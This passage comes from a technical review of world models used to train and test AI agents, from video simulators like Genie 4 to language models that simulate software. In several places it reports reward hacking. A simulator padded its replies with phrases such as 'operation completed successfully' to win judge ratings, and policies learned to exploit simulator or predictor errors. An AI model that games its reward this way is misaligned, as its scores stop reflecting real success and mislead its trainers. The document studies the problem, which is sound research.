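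The scores are also uncertain, because Genie 3 produces only pictures and a judge has to decide from the video whether the agent succeeded. Minecraft, by contrast, records whether the player holds a diamond. The SIMA Team tuned their Gemini judge to agree with human preferences on a small set of attempts. An agent that trains on a judge's scores can still learn to score well without succeeding at the task, and higher scores from a similar judge would not reveal this.

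The evidence for the same training loop is firmer in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not seen before. The agent practised in the game itself. At first it completed less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. By the end it completed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. The Gemini judge gave those scores, but the team also checked progress in the game directly. They gave a second agent, which had trained on tasks proposed by Gemini, instructions for the early stages. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is good evidence that the loop can teach skills in a working game, but it doesn't show whether a generated world can replace the game.

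The available controls also limit what an agent can learn. Hafner and colleagues point out that Genie 3 accepts only camera movements and a single general-purpose "interact" button. An agent can use these to practise walking to a mushroom, but not the sequence of menus and clicks needed to craft a pickaxe.

### What Genie 4 adds

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes real-time worlds with sound, more advanced physics, more natural human movement and steering by Gemini. A user can change the weather, move the camera or add a character by typing a request while the world is running. Trainers could use this to create rare events on demand, such as a snowstorm halfway through a delivery or a child stepping into the road.

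Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, also lists the model's limitations. Visual details can drift, and objects may change or fail to persist. These problems get worse as the simulation runs longer, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene. Complex interactions between several independent agents remain a research problem, and the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. A delivery robot could therefore practise on a plausible street in Genie 4, but it might not learn the layout of the street where it will work.

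Sources differ on how long a generated world lasts. The product page gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. A Chinese news report based on TechCrunch, 凤凰网's *谷歌DeepMind推出Genie 4* (2026), gives up to two minutes of consistent scenery, twice as long as Genie 3. However, the abstract of the earlier Genie 3 talk already described that model as consistent for "minutes". These figures may refer to different versions, or to how long a scene stays consistent rather than how long a session can last. Even two minutes is short for many tasks; when Dreamer 4 succeeded in making an iron pickaxe, it took 13 minutes on average.

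Google DeepMind's page on Genie 4 lists training agents such as SIMA among the model's future applications. It also shows an early robotics experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot's task. Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates a video of the robot carrying them out. The page gives no results from a physical robot.

Prompting a world model with captions is a weak test of a robot's plan. If a caption says the gripper lifts a glass, Genie 4 may show the glass rising even if the real gripper would have dropped it. To train the policy that moves the arm, a world model has to respond to the motor commands themselves and show the glass falling when those commands would make the real gripper drop it.

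### From generated video to real robots

Dreamer 4's world model can take such commands. Hafner and colleagues trained a version on 180 hours of video from a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The recordings included both failed and successful attempts. People could then steer the imagined arm to pick up objects, turn over a bowl and move a towel. But the researchers did not train a robot policy in the model or run one on a real arm, so the experiment tested only how good the model's predictions were.

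In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela, Hafner and colleagues ran an earlier version of Dreamer on physical robots. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. Dreamer trained the robot's policy on rollouts of a world model, and kept updating that model with data from the robot's latest movements. This is close to Sutton's Dyna loop. If the policy learned an action that worked only in the model, the robot soon tried it, and the result went into the training data. The method suits a small robot that can fall over safely, but it would be much harder to justify for a car.

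In *Ctrl-World* (2025), Guo, Shi, Chen and Finn trained a world model on about 95,000 recorded attempts by robot arms. They then ran an existing policy inside the model on instructions and objects that the policy handled badly, and trained the policy on the simulated attempts that succeeded. On a real arm, its success rate on such tasks rose from about 39% to 83%.

This is direct evidence that practice in generated video can improve a robot's behaviour in reality. However, the policy had already learned from a large amount of real robot data, so it could reach and grasp before this practice began. It learned from the simulated attempts to apply those movements to unfamiliar requests. A robot that had never grasped anything would depend far more on how accurately the video model simulates physics.

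A learned world model can also help compare finished policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted Veo, the company's video generator, to respond to a robot's actions. They ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in the generated video, then checked the results in more than 1,600 trials on real hardware across five tasks. The simulator was good at predicting which versions would do better, including in scenes with new objects or backgrounds.

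A simulator can be good enough to rank policies without being good enough to train them. If it scores every policy 20 percentage points too low, the best one still ranks first. But reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, which encourages policies that exploit the simulator's errors, a problem called model exploitation. A robotics team could therefore trust a simulator to discard its weakest policies, leaving only the best few to test on the real robot, before trusting it for training.

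## Can a language model stand in for software and the web?

An agent that uses software works mostly through text. It sends a command, a search query or a request to a tool, and reads what comes back. If a language world model wrote those replies, the agent could practise without the software. Real programs are much easier to practise on than real robots, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that running many virtual machines at once is expensive, and that most test environments offer only a small, fixed set of tasks. Other systems are private, so outsiders can't run them.

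### Learning to write the reply

A log of an agent at work alternates between the agent's actions and the software's replies. In the shop, the agent might ask for the stock level and read "2 units", then order five and read "Order accepted, arriving Tuesday". If $h_t$ is everything in the log before action $a_t$, and $o_{t+1}$ is the reply to that action, a model's probability for the log is

$$\prod_t p(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

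The factor $p(a_t \mid h_t)$ is a policy, and $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ is a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a language model can learn either one from the same logs by its usual method of predicting the next piece of text. Counting only prediction errors in the agent's lines during training produces an agent, while counting only those in the software's lines produces a simulator.

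*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one such simulator from Alibaba. It simulates seven kinds of environment: tools that an agent calls through MCP (a common protocol for connecting language models to other services), web search, a Linux terminal, software-engineering tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For phones, browsers and desktops, it predicts a text description of the screen instead of an image.

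Before a rollout, the model gets a prompt that lists the available actions and often describes the starting state. The prompt can also specify what should happen. In one example, the simulated computer has only 2 GB of free disk space. If the agent installs a large package, the download should finish, the unpacking should fail with an error, and a later check should show that the disk is full. Because there is no real disk, the model has to keep these results consistent itself.

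The Qwen Team trained the model in three stages, using more than 10 million recorded trajectories. Nearly all of them went into the first stage, where the model learned to predict replies directly. The team added texts on law, medicine, finance and other fields because simulating a hospital's records system, for example, takes some medical knowledge. Many recorded replies repeat the request, and copying teaches a model little about the environment. The team therefore measured how much new vocabulary each reply contained, and counted only 5% of the text in the replies with the least towards the training error.

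In the second stage, the model learned from 7,094 worked examples to reason before replying. Suppose an agent requests a page from a local web server and pipes the result into another program. The model might reason that the server never started because Node.js is missing, so the request returns nothing and the other program will fail with a particular error.

The third stage used reinforcement learning, drawing on about 92,000 recorded trajectories. A language model acted as the judge, comparing each predicted reply with the real one and rating its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. These ratings made up 90% of the reward, and programs that checked for definite errors supplied the rest. The simulator learned to raise its ratings by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The program checks helped to counter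 this because such phrases cannot influence them. The team also tried asking the judge whether a reply could have come from a real environment, but training barely improved. When the predicted reply was almost identical to the real one, the judge did little better than guessing.

### Plausible replies

To measure fidelity, the Qwen Team collected 2,170 real replies to the actions of strong AI agents. Each simulator received the true history up to that point and had to predict the reply. The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.80. Before the special training, the same model scored 54.74. The smaller version improved more with training, from 47.73 to 56.39.

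These scores are average ratings, so 58.71 does not mean that 59% of the replies were right. Three judges agreed closely on the ranking of the simulators but gave different absolute scores. The published scores come from GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three.

Search was the hardest domain. Qwen-AgentWorld had the best score there, 37.82, compared with 68.49 for software engineering. If an agent creates three files and lists the folder, the simulator can predict almost all of the reply from the history, but search results also depend on pages it may never have seen and on changes since its training.

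This test covers one reply at a time, always after a true history, so it doesn't measure how errors accumulate over a rollout. It also checks only the text the agent would see. A plausible reply is weak evidence that a simulator would correctly track the hidden state, such as the records in a database.

### A correct reply with the wrong records

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a language model can predict changes to the hidden state. It used 400 tool calls from 167 small programs, such as a fund manager's database and a login system. For each call, the model received all the stored data and the tool's code, so it had nothing to remember. It then had to write the program's reply and list every change to the data. The correct answers came from running the real code.

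Seven leading models were almost perfect when the data should stay the same, which they could achieve by listing no changes. When the data should change, they got the new state exactly right only 10% to 23% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of changes:

| Changes to the stored data | New state exactly right, lowest to highest of seven models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
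| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive changes. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar counts as ten changes, all following one pattern. Checking a one-time password makes only five changes, but they affect three different records and each needs its own reasoning. Results were similar in a larger test of 1,300 calls, with 1% to 6% exactly right at five changes and 6% to 24% at seven.

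Some errors occurred because the models predicted what such programs usually do instead of following the code. In one call, an agent submitted three wildlife sightings. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models wrongly reported that valid latitudes were invalid. In another call, an agent marked a task as complete, and DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already complete, although the data in the prompt listed it as in progress.

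An agent would have trouble noticing many of the errors. Liu and colleagues found that when a call involved three or more changes and the new state was wrong, four of the seven models still gave exactly the right visible reply in 50% to 64% of cases. For example, a simulated shop could confirm that a customer had returned an item but fail to add it to the stock. If the agent later promised that item to someone else, the simulator might reject the sale, and training would penalise a sensible decision.

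The main tests ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Turning it on raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 10% to 19% on calls that change the data. The other models' scores hardly changed, and the best reached 24.7%. Several of these models now have stronger successors, which may do better.

Part of the shortfall comes from values that no simulator could predict. The password check, for example, records the time at which it runs. Qwen3.5-397B listed all five correct fields, but its answer counted as wrong because its time was 34 seconds off. Times and automatically generated record numbers appear in 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. GPT-5.4 got 19% of those calls exactly right, and its score would rise to only about 42% if every failure involving such a value counted as a success. A designer could remove this problem by having ordinary code supply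 the times and record numbers.

EnvSimBench included the model that Qwen-AgentWorld was built from, but not Qwen-AgentWorld itself. Special training can help on this test too. Liu and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on 6,230 examples from other programs. It got 45.3% of all 400 calls right, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models, but it got only 2% right on calls with five changes.

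### From one reply to a whole episode

Simulators can be much more accurate when the environment is small and they have been trained on it. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to simulate five text environments. After training on 40,000 recorded episodes, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted the next reply exactly 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld, a game of household chores, and 98.6% in SciWorld, a game of simple science experiments. The researchers also gave it a full description of each game's starting state. In WebShop, a simulated online store with many products, it reached 79% after 70,000 episodes. On a varied collection of software tools, it reached 49%.

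ALFWorld has one set of rules, and the simulator learned them from thousands of episodes. The large models in EnvSimBench had to follow code from 167 different programs without similar training. A language model can therefore learn one small environment very well and still fail to execute unfamiliar code.

Li and colleagues also tested whole episodes by letting an agent attempt a task in the simulator, then replaying its actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded on average 0.96 times as often as agents acting in the real game. In WebShop, the ratio was 0.67. GPT-4o, for example, succeeded in 29% of tasks in the real store, 17% in the simulated one, and 17% when the researchers replayed its simulated actions in the real store. The simulator seems to have caused many failures but few false successes. When the researchers started the simulation from real search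 results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

Simulators can also accept actions that would fail in the real environment. In TextWorld, a text adventure, GPT-4o-mini completed every task in the simulator, but its actions worked in only 69% of the real games. The simulator was trained on recordings of GPT-4o, a stronger agent that makes fewer pointless moves, so its training data had fewer examples of what happens after such moves. In SciWorld, training the simulator on recordings from four different agents instead of GPT-4o alone raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, with the same total number of episodes. This matters for training agents because an agent that is still learning makes many moves that a skilled one would not.

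### Agents that practised on simulated software

Imperfect simulators have still produced better agents. In DreamGym, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recordings of real environments and used it to simulate them. The model describes a web page as a short list of its elements, leaving out most of the underlying code, and looks up similar recorded steps before it responds. It also takes tasks that the agent solves about half the time and invents variations on them.

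In WebShop, agents trained entirely in DreamGym did about as well as agents trained on 80,000 steps in the real environment. With one training algorithm, an 8-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 63.9% after simulated practice and 65.0% after real practice. In ALFWorld, real practice was better in all six comparisons, by 2 to 9 percentage points. With 5,000 real steps added after the simulated practice, the DreamGym agents beat the agents with 80,000 real steps in nine of twelve comparisons across the two environments.

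DreamGym's clearest advantage was on WebArena, a set of realistic websites that are hard to reset. Agents trained in DreamGym succeeded in 9.1% to 14.5% of tasks, compared with 4.8% to 7.3% for agents trained on the sites themselves. The paper's text gives success rates above 30%, but its results table contradicts this. The DreamGym agents never used the real environments in training, but the simulator had learned from real data in the form of thousands of recorded steps.

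*Simia*, a project at Microsoft, used general-purpose models as simulators without special training. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 and o4-mini descriptions of the available tools and one example conversation at a time, and had them write complete new conversations. When a simulated agent asked for a customer's details, the simulator made up an address and a date of birth. The researchers then trained smaller models to imitate the agent's side of these conversations.

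One 8-billion-parameter agent scored 23.8 before this training on a test of airline and retail customer service in which a language model plays the customer. Imitating the original examples alone raised its score to 35.7, and imitating the simulated conversations raised it to 49.3. Reinforcement learning, with o4-mini as both the environment and the judge, added only 1.7 points. Most of the gain came from imitating conversations in which a much stronger model had written both the agent's lines and the software's replies. Those conversations are useful training data, but the gain is weak evidence that the simulated software was accurate.

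The Qwen Team used reinforcement learning on a larger scale. They started with a few recordings of OpenClaw, an agent platform for everyday work such as email, scheduling and file management, and created 4,000 variations for Qwen-AgentWorld to simulate, though it had not been trained on OpenClaw. Training in these simulations raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval, a test of such work, and from 47.9 to 55.0 on the team's own test. When Qwen3.6-Plus simulated the environments instead, the agent reached only 66.7 and 47.8. Qwen3.6-Plus had scored about eight points lower than Qwen-AgentWorld for fidelity, so a more faithful simulator seems to have made the training more useful.

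A second experiment used tools such as databases, file systems and note-taking applications. When the simulator had no special instructions, practice lowered the agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test that covers 32 applications, from 32.4 to 31.5. With detailed instructions, the score rose to 36.1 instead. On another test, MCPMark, the agent's score rose from 21.5 to 24.6 without the instructions and to 33.8 with them.

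The team instructed the simulator to create difficulties, such as intermittent errors and incomplete results, that would expose the agent's weaknesses. They also gave it a description of the hidden state behind the task, including database contents and permissions, taken from successful runs in real environments. The experiment does not separate the effect of the difficulties from that of the description. EnvSimBench suggests that describing the hidden state is not enough for exact simulation, but without a description a simulator has to invent the records as it goes along. The Qwen Team attribute the failure of plain simulation to this lack of grounding. If they are right, the method still needs access to real software, or at least good records of it.

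### When a simulated search engine beat a live one

For web search, the Qwen Team built 1,000 fictional worlds instead of copying the real web. Each world has a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One includes a 2029 smartphone market ranking with real brands and made-up models. Qwen-AgentWorld generated search results and web pages to fit these facts. Because the facts were invented, the agent had to search for the answers. The fictional setting also reduced the risk that the agent would mistake an invented fact for a real one.

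The team then tested the agent on WideSearch, which involves filling in tables with facts from the real web. The score combines the share of required cells the agent fills correctly with the share of its answers that are correct. During the first 60 training steps, the agent that practised in fictional worlds reached 50.3, while one that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6.

The team deliberately made the simulated search engine less helpful than a real one by instructing it to leave full answers out of the short summaries on the results page. The agent trained with it therefore had to open pages to find what it needed, and the number it opened per task rose from 2.5 to 4.0. The live engine's summaries often contained enough information, so the agent trained with that engine learned to open fewer pages, and its number fell from 2.5 to 1.5. Both agents cut their searches from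 about five per task to three and a half.

WideSearch rewards complete tables, so an agent that reads whole pages has an advantage. The result shows that a simulator can teach a useful habit that real conditions discourage, but not that simulated search is generally better for training. A live search engine with shortened summaries might have taught the same habit, and testing one would show how much of the advantage came from the summaries alone. The agents presumably practised on different questions, since the live web has no answers about invented phones. Sixty steps is also early in training, so the agent with the live engine might have caught up later.

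The habit also has a cost. If someone asks for a shop's opening hours and the summary already gives them, opening four pages wastes time. Whoever writes the simulator's instructions has to know which habits the real job will reward. (The Qwen Team also trained agents to predict replies themselves, which bears more on planning than on simulated practice.)

### Generating the program instead of its replies

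A language model can also write the software once and let a computer run it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 small applications in this way, for areas such as shopping, travel and finance. The process for each one runs as follows:

1. Describe an application, such as an online shop, and write ten tasks that its users might want done.
2. Design a database that can support those tasks, and fill it with sample records.
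3. Write the tools that read and change the database. An average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
4. Write a check for each task that compares the database before and after the agent's work.
5. Run each generated part, and send any error message back to GPT-5 for correction, up to five times.

The language model costs about $57 per hundred applications. After that, each action by the agent runs ordinary code. If the agent cancels an order, the code updates the record that every later query reads, so those queries will show the cancellation unless the code has a bug.

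To compare this with direct simulation, Wang and colleagues trained one set of agents on 526 of the generated applications, and another on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 writing the replies. The table gives the scores of the 8-billion-parameter agent on three outside tests.

| Test | Before training | GPT-5 writes the replies | Generated code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
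| τ²-bench (customer service) | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| MCP-Universe (real online tools) | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 |

Code also did better for agents with 4 and 14 billion parameters on all three tests, though sometimes by only a point or two. This direct comparison on shared tasks favours code for software of this kind. But the simulator was an ordinary GPT-5, with neither the special training of Qwen-AgentWorld nor detailed instructions about the hidden state, so the study doesn't show whether code would beat a specialised simulator.

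The generated programs also had many bugs. Two language models reviewed 100 of them, and one reported bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. Most of these bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but the reviewers estimated that bugs blocked 14% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively. Bugs in code are at least repeatable, so a programmer can find one and fix it for every later run.

Checking success with code alone was also unreliable, because a bug could make a completed task look incomplete. Training produced better agents when GPT-5 set the reward using both the database check and the record of the agent's actions. The 8-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 65.9 on the function-calling test, compared with 60.0 when the reward came from code alone and 55.5 when GPT-5 set it without the database check.

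The variety of training applications also mattered. When the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on only ten applications, its performance fell sharply, probably because it learned the peculiarities of those ten. Its performance improved with 100 applications and again with 526. Training helped less on long tasks. It raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's score by only about one point on the function-calling problems that needed the most steps.

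Wang and colleagues left out web browsing and information retrieval because their method suits applications built around a database. Nobody can write a program that holds the contents of the web the way one can hold a shop's orders. The Qwen Team similarly say that their own approach is less reliable than code but can cover search engines and other services that are impractical to rebuild.

A simulator of the shop could combine the two methods. Code would track the stock, the time and the order numbers, and a language model would write the supplier's emails. The difficulty would be keeping the two consistent. If the supplier offered half the order on Friday and the rest at a discount, the code would need a way to record that offer, or the next email might contradict it.

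## Do agents plan better when they simulate before acting?

Game-playing programs plan much better when they simulate before acting. Language agents have had mixed results, and some plan worse with a simulator, even a perfect one. The benefit depends largely on how the agent uses the predictions.

In planning by lookahead, an agent proposes a few actions, simulates and scores each one, carries out the best, and starts again from what really happened. The shop's agent did this when it compared order sizes. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Because each round starts from a real observation, an error in one simulation doesn't carry over into the next. The loop can still fail if the best action isn't among the proposals, the simulator is wrong, or the score favours the wrong outcome.

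### MuZero and the advantages of games

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a model it has learned from play. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the actual rules of the game. MuZero first turns the board or the recent screen images into a list of numbers, $s^0$. It then applies two learned functions:

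$$r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k).$$

The function $g$ takes a state $s$ and an action and returns the reward and the next state. The function $f$ takes a state and estimates which actions are promising, $p$, and how well the game will go from there, $v$. The numbers in $s$ only have to give the right rewards, values and moves, even if they aren't enough to redraw the board. This property is called value equivalence.

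To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows actions that look promising or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, $f$ estimates the position's value, and the search averages that estimate into the value of every action on the path. MuZero ran 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Training then moved the policy towards the moves the search had tried most often, so planning also improved the policy that guided later searches.

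MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, it planned as well as a program with a perfect model, even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well even when it chose moves using its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate and that the policy had already learned most of what the search could teach it.

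Games suit this method because a finished game gives an exact result, the rules never change, and practice data is easy to generate. MuZero could collect 20 billion frames of Atari play to correct its model. Simulating a move is also fast, so the program can simulate hundreds per decision. Even the shop is harder, because MuZero's $g$ returns a single next state for each action, whereas an order for five units can lead to several stock levels, depending on demand. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions for later work and did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

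### One step ahead on the web

Many of a web agent's actions, such as submitting an order, can't be undone. The agent can try several paths on a test website and reset the site after each, but it can't reset a real shop's records. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, therefore had an agent called WebDreamer simulate the results of its actions before taking them.

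WebDreamer uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to propose actions and discard irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, the model writes a short description of how the page would change. It then rates the imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages several ratings. In one example, an agent looking for a disk could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. The agent clicked "Electronics", which got the highest score, 0.8.

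The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. A reactive agent chooses each action without simulating. The tree-search agent explores real pages and resets the site, so Gu and colleagues could test it only on VisualWebArena, whose three websites run on the researchers' own machines. The other two tests use live websites.

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
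|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search on real pages | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer, simulating with GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, simulating with Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| WebDreamer, simulating with Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |

Simulating with GPT-4o helped on all three tests, though on Mind2Web-Live the gain was only five tasks. The last two rows show how much the simulator mattered. Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after training on 3.1 million automatically collected web interactions. Without that training, the agent using Qwen2-VL-7B as its simulator did slightly worse than the reactive agent on two tests.

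Gu and colleagues found that looking one step ahead worked best. To simulate further, the agent has to predict a page, imagine an action on it, and then predict the next page from that predicted page. The reactive agent completed fewer than one in five VisualWebArena tasks, so these results come from much weaker agents than those of late 2026.

### A perfect simulator that made agents worse

WebDreamer's program forces the agent to compare simulated outcomes. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let agents decide when to simulate. At each turn, the agent could either act in the real environment or try an action in a simulator and read the result.

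The nine models tested handle both images and text, and come from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The four agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

| Model | Success without simulator (%) | Success with optional simulator (%) | Cases with at least one simulation (%) |
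|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 99.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |

Six models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and the two GPT-5 models improved by a point or two on average. GPT-5 improved more than that on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%, and in Sokoban, from 6% to 14%. Requiring every agent to simulate before acting lowered performance further.

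The researchers also gave the models four sets of questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Five models used it on fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. Average accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point for any model. Most models rarely used the simulator on these visual questions, but on agent tasks usage varied greatly, and the model that used it most had the largest loss in performance.

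Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the failures. Agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without getting closer to the goal. Many also used the simulator to confirm a single guess. If the shop's agent simulates an order of ten units and the result is a profit, that prediction can be correct even though ordering five would have earned more. The researchers recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing them, as WebDreamer's loop does. In Qian and colleagues' forced condition, agents had to simulate before each action but did not have to compare alternatives.

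Agents that simulated more often succeeded less often, but the extra simulation may not be the cause, since agents may simulate more when a task is hard. Some agents may also have run out of turns, because in the published algorithm a simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited turns, just as a real action does. Agents might do better with a separate allowance for simulation.

### Prediction inside the agent

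An agent can also learn to predict the consequences of its actions without a separate simulator. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to reason about an action and predict the environment's reply. The agent called no tools and completed no tasks during this training. The team then tested it as an agent without training it further.

Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 33.25 to 39.55. It also improved on six other tests, including SWE-Bench Pro, which involves fixing software (from 42.2 to 47.4), WideSearch (from 33.4 to 46.2), and BFCL v4, which involves calling software functions (from 62.3 to 71.3). It improved on BFCL v4 even though the prediction training had included no function-calling data.

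The team also looked for turns in Terminal-Bench where the agent's reasoning stated what would happen next. These predictions matched what actually happened 69.9% of the time before training and 78.3% after it. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected messages to the list's address. Before training, the agent predicted that a new delivery route would solve the problem, and it kept changing routes until time ran out. After training, it predicted that the server would check the address against its list of known recipients before looking at any route, so it added the address to that list, and the mail went through.

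This example shows how a better prediction can lead to a better action. But the team compared the agent only with an earlier version of itself, so some of the gain could come from extra practice at general reasoning. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes a control that helps separate the effect of better prediction from that of extra practice. In the paper's method, RWML, an agent attempts tasks and records what followed each action. It then learns to predict those results, earning a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real result and 0 otherwise. The method removes most of the examples that are easy to predict.

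The researchers tested RWML with a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household chores and an 8-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench's customer service.

| Training | ALFWorld success (%) | τ²-Bench success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Same data, rewarded only for correct format | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Imitating the exact wording of results | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
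| RWML, then reinforcement learning on task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The format-only control had the same data and amount of training but improved very little, so most of RWML's gain comes from learning to predict consequences. On τ²-Bench, the share of tool calls with invented names or wrong arguments fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. Learning the exact wording of results lowered performance on both tests, perhaps because it rewards copying phrases that are irrelevant to what to do.

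In ALFWorld, practicing the task with a reward for success helped far more than RWML's prediction training alone, and combining the two worked best. The agent also has to be capable enough to turn better predictions into better decisions. The 7-billion-parameter model that improved in ALFWorld struggled to do this on the harder τ²-Bench.

### Predicting experiments before running them

Lookahead is especially attractive in machine-learning research, where testing one idea can mean training a whole model. *MLE-World* (2026) presents a model that predicts what a machine-learning program would print, including whether it would crash and what score it would get. Its training data include failed runs because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, the ones an agent most needs to avoid.

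*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests language models' predictions against more than 2,600 experiments, which took over 171,000 H100 GPU hours to run. The models ranked new ideas more accurately when shown records of past experiments. When an agent could run only a fixed number of experiments, using these records to choose among its ideas raised the best improvement it found by 15.8%. Using records from other research settings raised it by 11.6%.

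Several of the same researchers went on to use such predictions for training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, describe LM2LM, which teaches a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose better ways of training language models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every proposal. Lin and colleagues calculate that 25,600 proposals, at 45 processor-hours each, would cost over $16 million to test. LM2LM runs only 200 real experiments:

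1. Run 100 experiments and show the results to GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which serves as the predictor.
2. Have the Qwen model propose changes, and reward it according to the improvement that GPT-6 Sol predicts.
3. At three points during training, run some of the proposals with the highest predictions, and add the real results to the predictor's records.

Lin and colleagues then ran the trained model's proposals on tasks it had not seen. For ordinary language models, which generate text one piece at a time, its proposals reduced prediction error by 0.017 bits per byte on average. GPT-6 Sol's proposals reduced it by 0.006, even with 300 experimental records to consult. About 39% of the trained model's proposals made the result worse, compared with 30% for GPT-6 Sol with the records, but the trained model's successful proposals produced larger improvements. Generating the data cost $40,100,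 a third less than running 300 experiments.

The predictor was moderately accurate, picking the better of two proposals 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was enough for training because each update compared several proposals, so errors in individual comparisons could partly average out. The updates from real experiments in the third step kept the predictor useful. Without them, its accuracy fell from 72% to 37% as the Qwen model learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. For example, it predicted that a change to the training algorithm for NanoChat, a small language model, would improve the model, but the change made it worse. While this prediction went uncorrected, such changes grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for NanoChat. In the version with updates, the real result was added to the records early, and the share fell to 8%.

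Choosing which proposals to run also mattered. With the same budget of 200 experiments, testing randomly chosen proposals during training instead of high-scoring ones reduced the average improvement from 0.017 to 0.011 bits per byte. Training reinforces high-scoring proposals, so errors in their scores do the most damage.

### Does a capable agent already contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot become broadly capable without learning how its environment works. The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions. The agent must see the full state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another must stay fixed.

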